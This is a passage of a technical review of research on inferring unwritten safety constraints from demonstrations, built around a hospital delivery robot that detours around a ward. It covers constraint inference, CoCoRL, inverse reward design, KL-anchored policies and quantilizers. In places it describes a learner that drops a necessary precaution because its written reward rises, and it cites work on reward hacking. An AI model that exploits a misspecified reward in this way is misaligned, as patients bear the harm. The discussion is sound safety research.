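But a learner can be safe on one task even if the constraint it has inferred is badly wrong. If the policy player gets the common bonus for randomness, it visits every state it can reach some of the time. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the demonstrator never visited, whether or not it is dangerous. This does no harm on the original delivery, because the demonstrated route remains open. But it would close the robot's only safe route to the X-ray department, which lies off the second corridor.

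Demonstrations of other tasks supply the missing evidence. If someone else has driven down the second corridor to reach the X-ray department, the constraint player can no longer forbid it without penalising a demonstrator. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant-like robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty, using demonstrations of ten tasks with different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks recovered roughly the real walls, and the robot matched the demonstrators' reward and safety without training in the real maze.

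Their guarantee is weaker for new tasks. It holds on average over tasks drawn from the same source as the demonstrated ones, so a constraint that fails badly on one rare kind of delivery could still satisfy it. The number of demonstrated tasks required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

### What it would take to recover the true constraint

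A guarantee for every possible task requires knowing the true constraint. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine it exactly, apart from its scale. The learner needs as many demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. Each must behave optimally for their own task and lose reward because of the constraint, and no demonstrator's pattern of behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A hospital floor divided into a 20 by 20 grid, with four possible moves from each square, would require 1,600 demonstrators.

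The condition comes from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The space has one dimension for each combination of state and action, and the constraint is a flat boundary in it, with safe policies on one side. Locating that boundary takes as many independent points on it as the space has dimensions, and a demonstrator provides one only if the constraint holds that demonstrator back. Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is the wrong goal for realistic problems, because a learner that only has reason to visit part of the building doesn't need to know the limits elsewhere.

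Even with ideal data, a learner would recover a slightly different limit from the one the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the learner would find both the states that already break the limit and the states from which breaking it is unavoidable. If a heavily loaded robot needs two metres to stop from full speed, for example, a careful demonstrator will never drive it at that speed towards a patient one metre away. The recordings therefore contain no such state, and the learner forbids it along with the collision.

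This is useful for the same robot because it gives warning before the harm occurs. But the forbidden region depends on how the robot moves. In simulations with about 200 demonstrated tasks, Qadri and colleagues found that a sluggish vehicle produced a larger forbidden region than an agile one avoiding the same obstacle. An agile robot that inherits a constraint from a sluggish one will therefore avoid situations it could easily handle. The researchers suggest learning from several robots and forbidding only what all the resulting constraints forbid, but they have not tested this.

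Demonstrators also avoid places for reasons unrelated to safety. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) adapts the game to train a filter that corrects a controller's unsafe commands. The controller replaces the reward, since it defines what the demonstrator would do if safety were no concern. Yang and Sibai note that if the demonstrator departs from the controller inside the safe region, perhaps out of preference, the method will learn a constraint that forbids safe states.

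### Staying within combinations of safe behaviour

All of these methods measure what the demonstrator gave up, so they need to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, which is often unknown. Recordings of ordinary drivers, for example, don't include where each was going or how much of a hurry they were in. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that avoids this problem by not using the reward as evidence. It needs only demonstrations that are safe.

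It summarises each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by a list of average features $f(\pi_i)$, such as its speed or how often it leaves the road. The learner may then use any policy whose averages are a weighted mixture of the demonstrated ones,

$$f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

If every cost is a weighted sum of these features, each such policy is safe. Its expected cost is the same mixture of the demonstrators' expected costs, which are all below the limit, so it is below the limit too. This holds even if the demonstrators are not good at the task.

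Suppose one demonstrator passes close to a patient on 10 per cent of trips and another on 20 per cent, and both are within the hospital's unknown limit. CoCoRL permits any rate between the two. It rightly rules out 30 per cent, but it also rules out 5 per cent, because the data don't show that passing close less often is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that the permitted set is nevertheless the largest that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

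They also prove that a simpler approach, adding the same penalty to every task's reward, can be impossible even when the rewards are known. Suppose the hospital allows robots through the ward on one trip in ten. Going through the ward saves 4 points on a routine delivery and 8 on an urgent one, where each step loses twice as many points. The best permitted driver uses the full allowance in both cases. Using the ward on one trip in ten can be optimal only if the driver is indifferent between the routes. A penalty of 4 would make routine drivers indifferent, but it would send every urgent delivery through the ward. A penalty of 8 would make urgent drivers indifferent, but it would keep routine drivers out altogether. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their constraint separately for each task.

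In a simulated driving test at a crossroads, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy inside the permitted set, and the car defaulted to standing still before the crossroads. In the same test, policies from inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward to the demonstrations, mostly avoided crashes because crashing also lost reward. But they ignored the speed limit and the distance to other cars, because respecting these constraints reduced the reward.

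Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures can only replay what it has seen and may do very badly on a new task. That is fair when the features record every state and action, because matching the averages then means repeating the demonstrated behaviour in some proportion. Coarser features let the learner do things it has not seen. After learning from cars that turned left or right, CoCoRL drove straight across the junction safely and well. But coarser features also move part of the specification problem to the choice of features, so the designer has to know roughly what might matter. If no feature registers whether a patient is nearby, a policy can match all the demonstrated averages and still go through the ward.

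### Inventing the alternatives that the demonstrator declined

Most methods that use the reward need examples of forbidden behaviour, either from the learner trying it during training or from recordings someone supplies. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces Counterfactual KKT, which generates these examples from safe demonstrations. The method first trains a network on those demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.

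The method then adds random changes to the actions in a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps. It uses the learned model to simulate where the changed actions would lead and adds up the specified reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come. If this total is higher than the total for the demonstrator's own actions in the same model, the method keeps the alternative and trains a constraint network to mark it as forbidden.

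At the hospital junction, an imagined turn into the ward scores 6, more than the detour's 2, so the method uses it as a negative example. An imagined turn into the second corridor, which the likelihood rule would have banned, scores 0. The method discards that turn and, as a person would, draws no conclusion about whether the corridor is allowed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the selection is sound if the demonstrator's route is the best permitted one and the model's predictions and value estimates are exact. If an alternative scored higher without breaking the constraint, the demonstrator's route would not be the best permitted one. So every alternative that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere. The proof doesn't identify where, and in training the method raises the average constraint score over the whole stretch.

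The second half of the method applies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard description of the best choice under constraints, to the demonstrated actions. If a small change to an action would have raised the reward but the demonstrator didn't make it, a constraint that was exactly at its limit must have prevented the change. Zhang and colleagues penalise the network for departing from these conditions and for marking demonstrated steps as forbidden. They apply the conditions one step at a time because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

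They tested the result on five simulated walking and running robots, each with a constraint missing from its reward. They mainly compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from safe demonstrations and from recordings that may contain violations. The table gives the average number of steps that violated the constraint in a 1,000-step run.

| Robot | Unwritten limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
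|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Area behind the start | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell on every task, though the results varied widely between training runs. On the first task, the reward increases directly with the speed that the constraint limits, and the robot earned about 10 per cent less reward than the ICSDICE version. The walker's reward conflicts with its constraint in the same way, and it still broke its limit on 7 per cent of steps. In four simulated mazes, where a planner used the learned constraint to choose a path, the share of steps in forbidden areas fell from 14–21 per cent with ICSDICE to 4–9 per cent.

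Both halves of the method were necessary. When the network was trained only on the invented alternatives, it ranked safe and unsafe states fairly well but rejected every step in a test set of recordings, and the robots achieved almost nothing. Training it only on the KKT conditions made it too permissive on four of the five tasks.

Zhang and colleagues checked the invented alternatives against the true constraints. On each task, at least 92 per cent of the selected alternatives broke the limit at some point. But the random changes were large and might have broken the limit anyway. The researchers compared the selected alternatives with existing recordings, not with the alternatives the method rejected, so the check doesn't show how much the reward comparison contributed.

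The claim to need no unsafe data also applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' policies on the benchmark's 200,000 steps of lower-quality recordings, filtered by the learned constraint. Those recordings include violations, so a designer with only safe demonstrations would have to train the policy some other way.

The method also needs a specified reward whose slope it can calculate, and a reward given only on success has no useful slope. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the half-cheetah's reward with a learned approximation, violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per run, and they fell to 51 only when the approximation matched the reward's slope as well as its value. Far from the demonstrations, the learned model of the environment may be wrong about where a simulated action leads. Even with a perfect model, the proof assumes that the demonstrator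 found the best permitted route. If the demonstrator never noticed a quicker, safe corridor, the method will simulate the robot taking it, calculate a higher reward, and learn to forbid it.

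## Telling a constraint from a mistake

A driver who always steers the robot around the ward may be protecting the patients. The driver may also not know there is a route through the ward, or may have taken the corridor on the first day and kept using it. The robot may be too awkward to steer between the beds, or the driver may greatly overestimate the danger. Whatever the reason, the Q-filter treats the detour as a mistake, and constraint inference treats it as deliberate.

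### What repeated detours cannot show

When drivers only slightly favour the better route ($\beta = 0.1$), five independent detours are about 96 times as likely under a ban on the ward as under a free choice between the two routes. The table also covers the other explanations.

| Explanation | Probability of five detours | Better route for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The ward is off limits | 100% | Corridor |
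| The driver doesn't know the ward route | 100% | Ward |
| The driver can't steer between the beds | 100% | Ward |
| The driver wrongly thinks the ward is too dangerous to enter | 100% | Ward |
| The driver chose once and kept to it out of habit | 40% | Ward |
| The driver knows both routes and chooses afresh each time | 1% | Ward |

A driver who doesn't know the ward route takes the detour every time, just as a constrained driver does, so the recordings don't change the odds between those two explanations. Suppose the designer starts with a 10 per cent probability that the driver is constrained, 30 per cent that the driver doesn't know the route, and 60 per cent that the driver chooses afresh on each trip. After five detours, the probability of a fresh choice falls below 2 per cent, while ignorance rises to 74 per cent and a constraint to 25 per cent. Further detours by the same driver can't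 raise the probability of a constraint above 25 per cent, because ignorance remains three times as likely. A designer who never considered ignorance would be 94 per cent sure of the constraint after the same five trips.

If going through the ward does 10 points of harm with probability $q$ and none otherwise, that route is worth $6 - 10q$ on average, against 2 for the detour. The robot should therefore take the detour if the designer believes $q$ is above 0.4. The Q-filter acts as if $q$ were 0, and constraint inference acts as if it were close to 1.

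There is a good case for assuming that an inefficient demonstration is a mistake. The designer chose the reward function deliberately and probably tested it, whereas people take longer routes for many ordinary reasons. A robot that treats every inefficiency as a constraint can never improve on its demonstrator.

One reason to assume the demonstrator is competent is that wrongly dropping a detour is worse than wrongly keeping one. Keeping an unnecessary detour wastes 4 points a trip, while dropping a necessary one loses 6 points under the intended objective, and patients bear that loss. Dropping a necessary detour is also harder to notice, because the robot's return goes up.

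### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and blind spots. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

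$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner makes this equation true, such as one that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. So without assumptions about the planner, a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. The learner in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every state, so more recordings wouldn't help.

The hospital recordings fit both a good planner that is penalized for entering the ward and a planner that has no such penalty but overlooks the route through the ward.

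When several explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any. In one, the driver wants nothing and takes the corridor regardless. In another, the driver earns a point for whatever they do next. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as short as the sensible one, in which the driver hates delivering medicine and is as bad as possible at avoiding it.

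The other half of their argument is weaker. It requires the sensible explanation to be longer than the absurd ones, which they only conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to specify every human bias precisely, and that people disagree about what counts as one. Critics have objected that similar reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature, since a "law" that lists every event also fits the data. A sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

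Even if the critics are right, simplicity is little help to the hospital's designer, because "the driver avoids the ward" and "the driver doesn't know about the ward" are about equally short explanations. The designer does know most of the reward function, and so can rule out that the driver hates deliveries, but not that the driver overlooked a route.

Economists have a similar problem when they infer what people want from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts. On a hospital floor of 400 squares with four moves from each, a policy provides 1,200 independent numbers. Their general formula gives 641,201 unknowns, made up of the rewards, the discount factor and the driver's beliefs about where each move leads. Many of those beliefs are easy to fill in because a robot can't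 jump across the building, but the designer still has to make some assumptions.

Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate and explain their choices by the rewards. Constraint inference makes the same assumption. Where the reward is obvious, economists can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and inferred what the servers believed about their chances. The Q-filter also takes the reward as known, so any detour that lowers it must come from the driver's beliefs or skill.

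### Learning how a person goes wrong

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That assumption alone isn't enough, because a person who wants the opposite and plans backwards would satisfy it too. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward on some of the tasks.

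Their method first trains a neural network to reproduce the person's plans on the tasks with known rewards. It then freezes the network and searches for the reward that would make it produce the behaviour seen on the other tasks. They tested this on simulated agents with different biases. One underconfident agent overestimated the chance of slipping, so it planned a long detour around a penalty that it would probably never have hit. A method that assumed the agent's beliefs were accurate could take such a detour as evidence of a constraint.

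Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between behaviour and reward from data. For unfamiliar kinds of bias, its guarantee requires training demonstrations from people who behave the same way as the new demonstrator. A hospital could apply this by recording drivers on errands where it is confident the reward function is complete.

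Mistakes can even be informative if the learner knows what kind they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one they prefer.

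### Declaring how far a demonstrator may fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces a model of human error with a limit on its size. For each demonstrator $k$, the designer declares a number $\epsilon_k$, the most value that this person's behaviour could be losing under the true reward. A candidate reward $r$ remains possible if

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_k, r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

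where $J(\pi, r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $r$, on the paper's normalised scale. Each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible rewards.

Suppose the hospital ward carries a hidden penalty of $c$ points. The detour then scores $4 - c$ points below the best route if $c$ is less than 4, and matches the best route otherwise. If the designer says that the driver who took the detour is within 1 point of the best, $c$ must be at least 3. If another driver goes through the ward and is also within 1 point, $c$ can be at most 5.

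But a driver who doesn't know the ward route might be losing the full 4 points. The designer can rule out a penalty of zero only by declaring a limit below 4, which assumes the driver isn't making that mistake. The paper acknowledges that designers may not know these limits. It suggests treating them as settings, starting loose and tightening them gradually while checking performance.

Its grid experiment shows that demonstrators who are ignorant of different things can make up for what the others don't know. The grid had 20 portals, and demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. The score was how far the truly best route fell short of optimal under the reward that the method recovered, so zero was ideal. When each demonstrator knew a different single portal, the score fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A method based on the usual likelihood model barely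 improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high reward to whatever most demonstrators did. None of the portals was forbidden, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can distinguish ignorance from a constraint.

### What the written reward is evidence of

The designer's reward function is also a product of human behaviour, and it can contain mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, valid only for the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the test environment:

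$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true return in } \tilde M \text{ of a robot trained on } \tilde r\right]\right).$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the true one and $\tilde M$ the test environment. The number $\beta$ now describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

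Suppose the hospital's designer was choosing between a reward function with no ward penalty and one with a penalty of 10, and that $\beta = 1$. If patients were in the ward during the tests, the designer saw the unpenalised robot drive past them. A designer who cared about this would have accepted it with a probability of 0.25 per cent, and one who saw no harm in it with a probability of 98 per cent. Leaving out the penalty is then evidence of about 400 to 1 that the designer doesn't want the penalty. But if the ward was empty during the tests, both reward functions produced the same behaviour, so leaving out the penalty is no evidence either way.

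Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the designer forgets that lava exists. The test maps are 5 per cent lava, and a robot that follows the written reward literally may drive across it. Because the training map has no lava, any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The inverse-reward-design robot therefore samples several possible rewards and chooses the route that does best in the worst case, which goes around the lava.

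The inverse-reward-design robot entered lava less often than the literal robot, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings per square. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The inverse-reward-design robot had a harder inference because it had to account for behaviour planned on the labels, which don't vary linearly with the raw readings.

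The robot's caution extends to anything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for comparing rewards, and the choice of reference point affects what the robot does. For example, if every candidate reward gives the starting position a value of zero, a sufficiently uncertain robot will try to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that making good use of the uncertainty will require asking the designer follow-up questions.

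### When the demonstrations and the written reward conflict

If the designer tested the robot in a full ward and still left out the penalty, the written reward is strong evidence against a constraint that the detours seem to support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) for such conflicts. MIRD takes two rewards as input and keeps a range of possible rewards. The inputs could be the written reward and a reward inferred from demonstrations.

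To draw one reward from the range, MIRD picks a random proportion $b$ between 0 and 1. It simulates a set of runs in which a proportion $b$ follows one input reward and the rest follow the other, then fits a single reward to the set as if one person had produced it. Repeating this many times gives a probability distribution over rewards. In the hospital, the share of trips that take the ward route would range from none to all, depending on the reward drawn.

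Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties such a distribution should have. The table compares MIRD with a variant, MIRD-IF, which simulates runs from every reward that can be made by taking each weight from one input or the other.

| Desired property | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for each input having some of its weights wrong | No | Yes |
| Includes every compromise between the inputs' priorities | No | Yes |
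| Preserves behaviour on which the inputs agree | Yes | Only if every such mixture of weights also agrees |
| Gives the two inputs' behaviours similar probability | Yes | Yes |

Compromises matter when, for example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. An assistant should consider a flight that is fairly short and fairly cheap, and check with her before booking. Preserving agreement lets the robot act without asking when both inputs lead to the same behavior, such as washing dishes with soap. But if both inputs are wrong in the same way, the robot will preserve the mistake.

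They prove that the worst reward in MIRD's distribution leads to behaviour no worse, on average, than following the worse of the two inputs. This guarantee is modest, because even if the hidden harm in the ward is 10, the robot could still go through the ward every time in the worst case.

The experiments used a simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and then make the dough into cake or avocado toast, or it can use the flour directly for pasta. None of these steps can be undone. A planner penalises any action that reduces the robot's ability to satisfy the other rewards in the distribution.

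In one test, one input gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF left the flour unused, which also keeps pasta possible, because both scores of 3 might be wrong and pasta might be best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider either result right for some purposes, since more protection against errors in the inputs means less use of what the inputs agree on.

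In another test, one input rewarded only toast and the other gave a smaller reward for cake. Adding the two rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF led to toast least often. With them, the agent usually made dough and stopped, but sometimes it did nothing because the fitting step had given dough a negative reward that neither input contained.

The hospital junction has no option like the dough that lets the robot avoid committing to a route. A robot that refused to commit would have to wait there with the medicine until someone answered its question. The method also needs a complete model of the environment and a list of all its states. The experiments didn't test whether the distribution helps a robot choose good questions.

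### Observations that separate the explanations

More recordings of one driver on one route can't show whether the driver is following a constraint or acting out of ignorance, but other observations can, because the explanations predict different results for them. The table covers the case where the constraint exists to protect patients and all drivers know about it.

| Explanation | Other drivers | Same driver, ward empty | Same driver, after seeing the ward route |
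|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Go round | Goes through | Goes round |
| Ignorance | Some go through | Goes round | Goes through |
| Habit | Some go through | Goes round | Goes round |
| Clumsiness | Skilled ones go through | Goes round | Goes round |
| Excessive caution | Calmer ones go through | Goes through | Goes round |

**Agreement across drivers and tasks.** Suppose again that the constraint starts with a probability of 10 per cent and that, if it doesn't exist, one driver in three doesn't know the ward route. Five detours by one driver raise that probability only to 25 per cent. One detour by each of five drivers raises it to 59 per cent, and five detours by each of them raise it to 96 per cent. These figures assume that the drivers learned the building independently. If they all took the same induction tour, they may all be unaware of the ward route for the same reason.

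Evidence from other tasks also helps. If a driver regularly takes meals into the ward, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the designer also learns that the ward isn't off limits for every purpose. The multi-task game uses this kind of evidence.

**Caution only when something is at risk.** A driver who goes round the ward when it is full and through it when it is empty knows the route and can steer it. In a similar example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker either because she wants to win and thinks her hand is stronger, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and thinks his is stronger. They say that in practice we could tell which by watching her play when she knew Bob's hand, but that this relies on assumptions about people that behaviour alone can't justify. In the hospital example, we must assume that the driver plans the same way whether or not patients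 are present.

An overcautious driver also relaxes when the ward is empty. To detect excessive caution, the designer could vary the number of patients and compare the driver's choices with the measured risk. Some real constraints apply even when nobody is there. A careful driver will go round a sterile ward even when it is empty, and the test will misclassify the constraint as habit.

**Caution that persists.** Suppose someone shows the driver the ward route and the driver then makes five more detours. A driver who knows both routes and has no reason to avoid the ward would make all five detours about 1 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. On the earlier figures, the probability of a constraint rises from 25 to 97 per cent. This test mainly rules out ignorance, because a driver could also keep making detours out of habit, clumsiness or excessive caution. The person showing the route must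 not recommend it, or a careful driver may take the recommendation as permission.

Trips made soon after the demonstration may be experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning a task. If the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, an observer who copies the learner's latest choice in each state will eventually do nearly as well as possible. But the paper proves that this observer can't reliably recover how much the learner values each action. The driver's later trips could therefore show that the corridor is right without showing how large the ward penalty should be. The result assumes that the learner receives the true reward after every action, whereas a driver may not notice having frightened a patient.

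Asking someone can separate all five explanations at once. If there is a 25 per cent chance of a constraint, the ward route averages 3.5 points under the intended objective, and the detour earns 2. A robot that knew whether there was a constraint would go through the ward only if there was none, and would average 5. A reliable answer therefore adds an average of 1.5 points to every later trip, which probably far outweighs the minute it takes someone to reply.

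The answer may not be reliable, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A driver who goes round out of habit may sincerely say they do it for the patients. Looking directly at how the demonstrator decides would avoid this problem, but nobody can read a driver's brain in that way. Researchers are trying it with language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to investigate whether its poor moves in a gridworld come from wrong beliefs, wrong preferences or a failure to act on either.

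The driver can also explain why they went round the ward, perhaps because the joystick sticks, while the designer can decide whether a robot should drive past patients. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies how to target questions when a reward function is underspecified. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions should be relevant and timely, so a household robot shouldn't ask about the colour of the walls when it should be baking a cake. The delivery robot should ask about the ward before its first trip through it.

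## Holding the learner close to the demonstrator's behaviour

One option for a designer who can't find out why the driver avoids the ward is to train the robot to keep the detour anyway. The designer fits an *anchor policy* to the demonstrations, usually by behaviour cloning. The learner then maximises the specified reward minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the anchor's. This penalty applies regardless of the critic's estimates, whereas a Q-filter drops the cloning loss as soon as the critic assigns a higher value to another action.

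### The price of departing from the anchor

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's policy $\pi$ and the anchor $\pi_0$. Treat each delivery as one choice between routes, and let $R(a)$ be the specified value of route $a$. The learner then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(a)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

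where $\tau$, the temperature, sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves in a few lines. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\tau}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $R(a) = \tau \log\left(Z\,\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)\right)$. Put this into the objective and the anchor cancels, leaving

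$$-\tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \tau \log Z.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the learner should take each action with probability proportional to its anchor probability times $e^{R/\tau}$.

In the delivery example, the ward route is worth 6 and the detour 2. Suppose the anchor takes the ward route 2 per cent of the time. At $\tau = 1$, the 4-point advantage multiplies the odds of taking the ward route by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises its probability from 2 to 53 per cent. The table also gives the average intended value per trip, first if the ward route does 10 points of harm and then if it does none.

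| Temperature | Trips through the ward | Intended value, harm of 10 | Intended value, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 2% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 13% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 53% | −1.2 | 4.1 |
| No penalty | 100% | −4 | 6 |

The last column shows the downside of keeping unexplained caution. If the driver didn't know about the ward route, a robot trained at $\tau = 4$ repeats the driver's mistake on 95 per cent of trips. The penalty doesn't distinguish constraints from errors, so the designer's choice of $\tau$ applies to both.

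Unlike the Q-filter's effect, the penalty's effect depends on the size of the gain. At $\tau = 1$, a shortcut that improves on the demonstrated route by only 0.1 points raises an anchored learner's use of it from 2 per cent of trips to 2.2 per cent. This protects precautions that sacrifice little reward, where an override is most likely to be wrong. Precautions that sacrifice a lot of reward get much less protection. If the ward route were 40 points better than the detour, even a learner at $\tau = 4$ would take it on 99.8 per cent of trips. A designer choosing $\tau$ therefore needs some idea of how much reward the unforeseen shortcuts will add.

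### The direction of the penalty

KL divergence isn't symmetrical. The formula above puts the learner's policy first, so it averages over the learner's actions. If the learner gives any probability to an action that the anchor never takes, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the penalty, which no finite reward can outweigh.

Some methods put the anchor first and penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over what the anchor does. An action that the anchor never takes contributes nothing to this average. The learner pays only for doing less of what the anchor does. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, give the best policy under this penalty as

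$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau\,\pi_0(a)}{\lambda - R(a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that the anchor takes every action at least occasionally. When it never enters the ward, the calculation is simpler. If the learner enters on a share $p$ of trips, its objective is $2 + 4p + \tau\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1 - \tau/4$.

| Anchor's trips through the ward | Penalty | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 4$ |
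|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Policy first | 53% | 13% | 5% |
| 2% | Anchor first | 76% | 52% | 14% |
| None | Policy first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Anchor first | 75% | 50% | 0% |

When the anchor comes first, whether the driver occasionally used the ward or never did makes almost no difference at low temperatures. A strong enough penalty still keeps the robot out, but the strength required rises with the gain from the shortcut. A shortcut worth 8 points more than the detour would need $\tau = 8$. For learners that train on recordings alone, Zhao and colleagues suggest fixing this by allowing only actions that the anchor takes.

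The two penalties also differ as warning signals. In a simulation, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) moved 5 per cent of a policy's probability to a new behaviour far from anything the anchor did. Both divergences started at 0.04. The anchor-first divergence rose to 0.09 and would have been about as small at any distance, while the policy-first divergence rose to 0.75 and grew with the square of the distance.

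Putting the policy first also has a weakness, because it lets the policy collapse onto one of the anchor's habits and abandon the others, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains in a study of chess programs. Suppose the driver sounds the horn at a blind corner on one trip in ten. If the learner never does, the policy-first penalty is about $0.1\tau$ points, so the learner could drop the horn to save a tiny amount of time. The anchor-first penalty grows without limit as the learner's probability of sounding the horn approaches zero. A designer who wants to keep the robot out of the ward should therefore put the policy first, while one who worries about losing occasional courtesies has some reason to put the anchor first.

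### Quantilizers

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can still make a rare action common. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which prevents this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it, a quantilizer ranks everything the anchor might do by specified value, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the anchor's probability, and chooses at random from what remains. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best tenth of the anchor's behaviour.

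Discarding the rest and rescaling can multiply an action's probability by $1/q$ at most. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the anchor's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what $c$ measures, so it is useful when a constraint is missing from the reward function.

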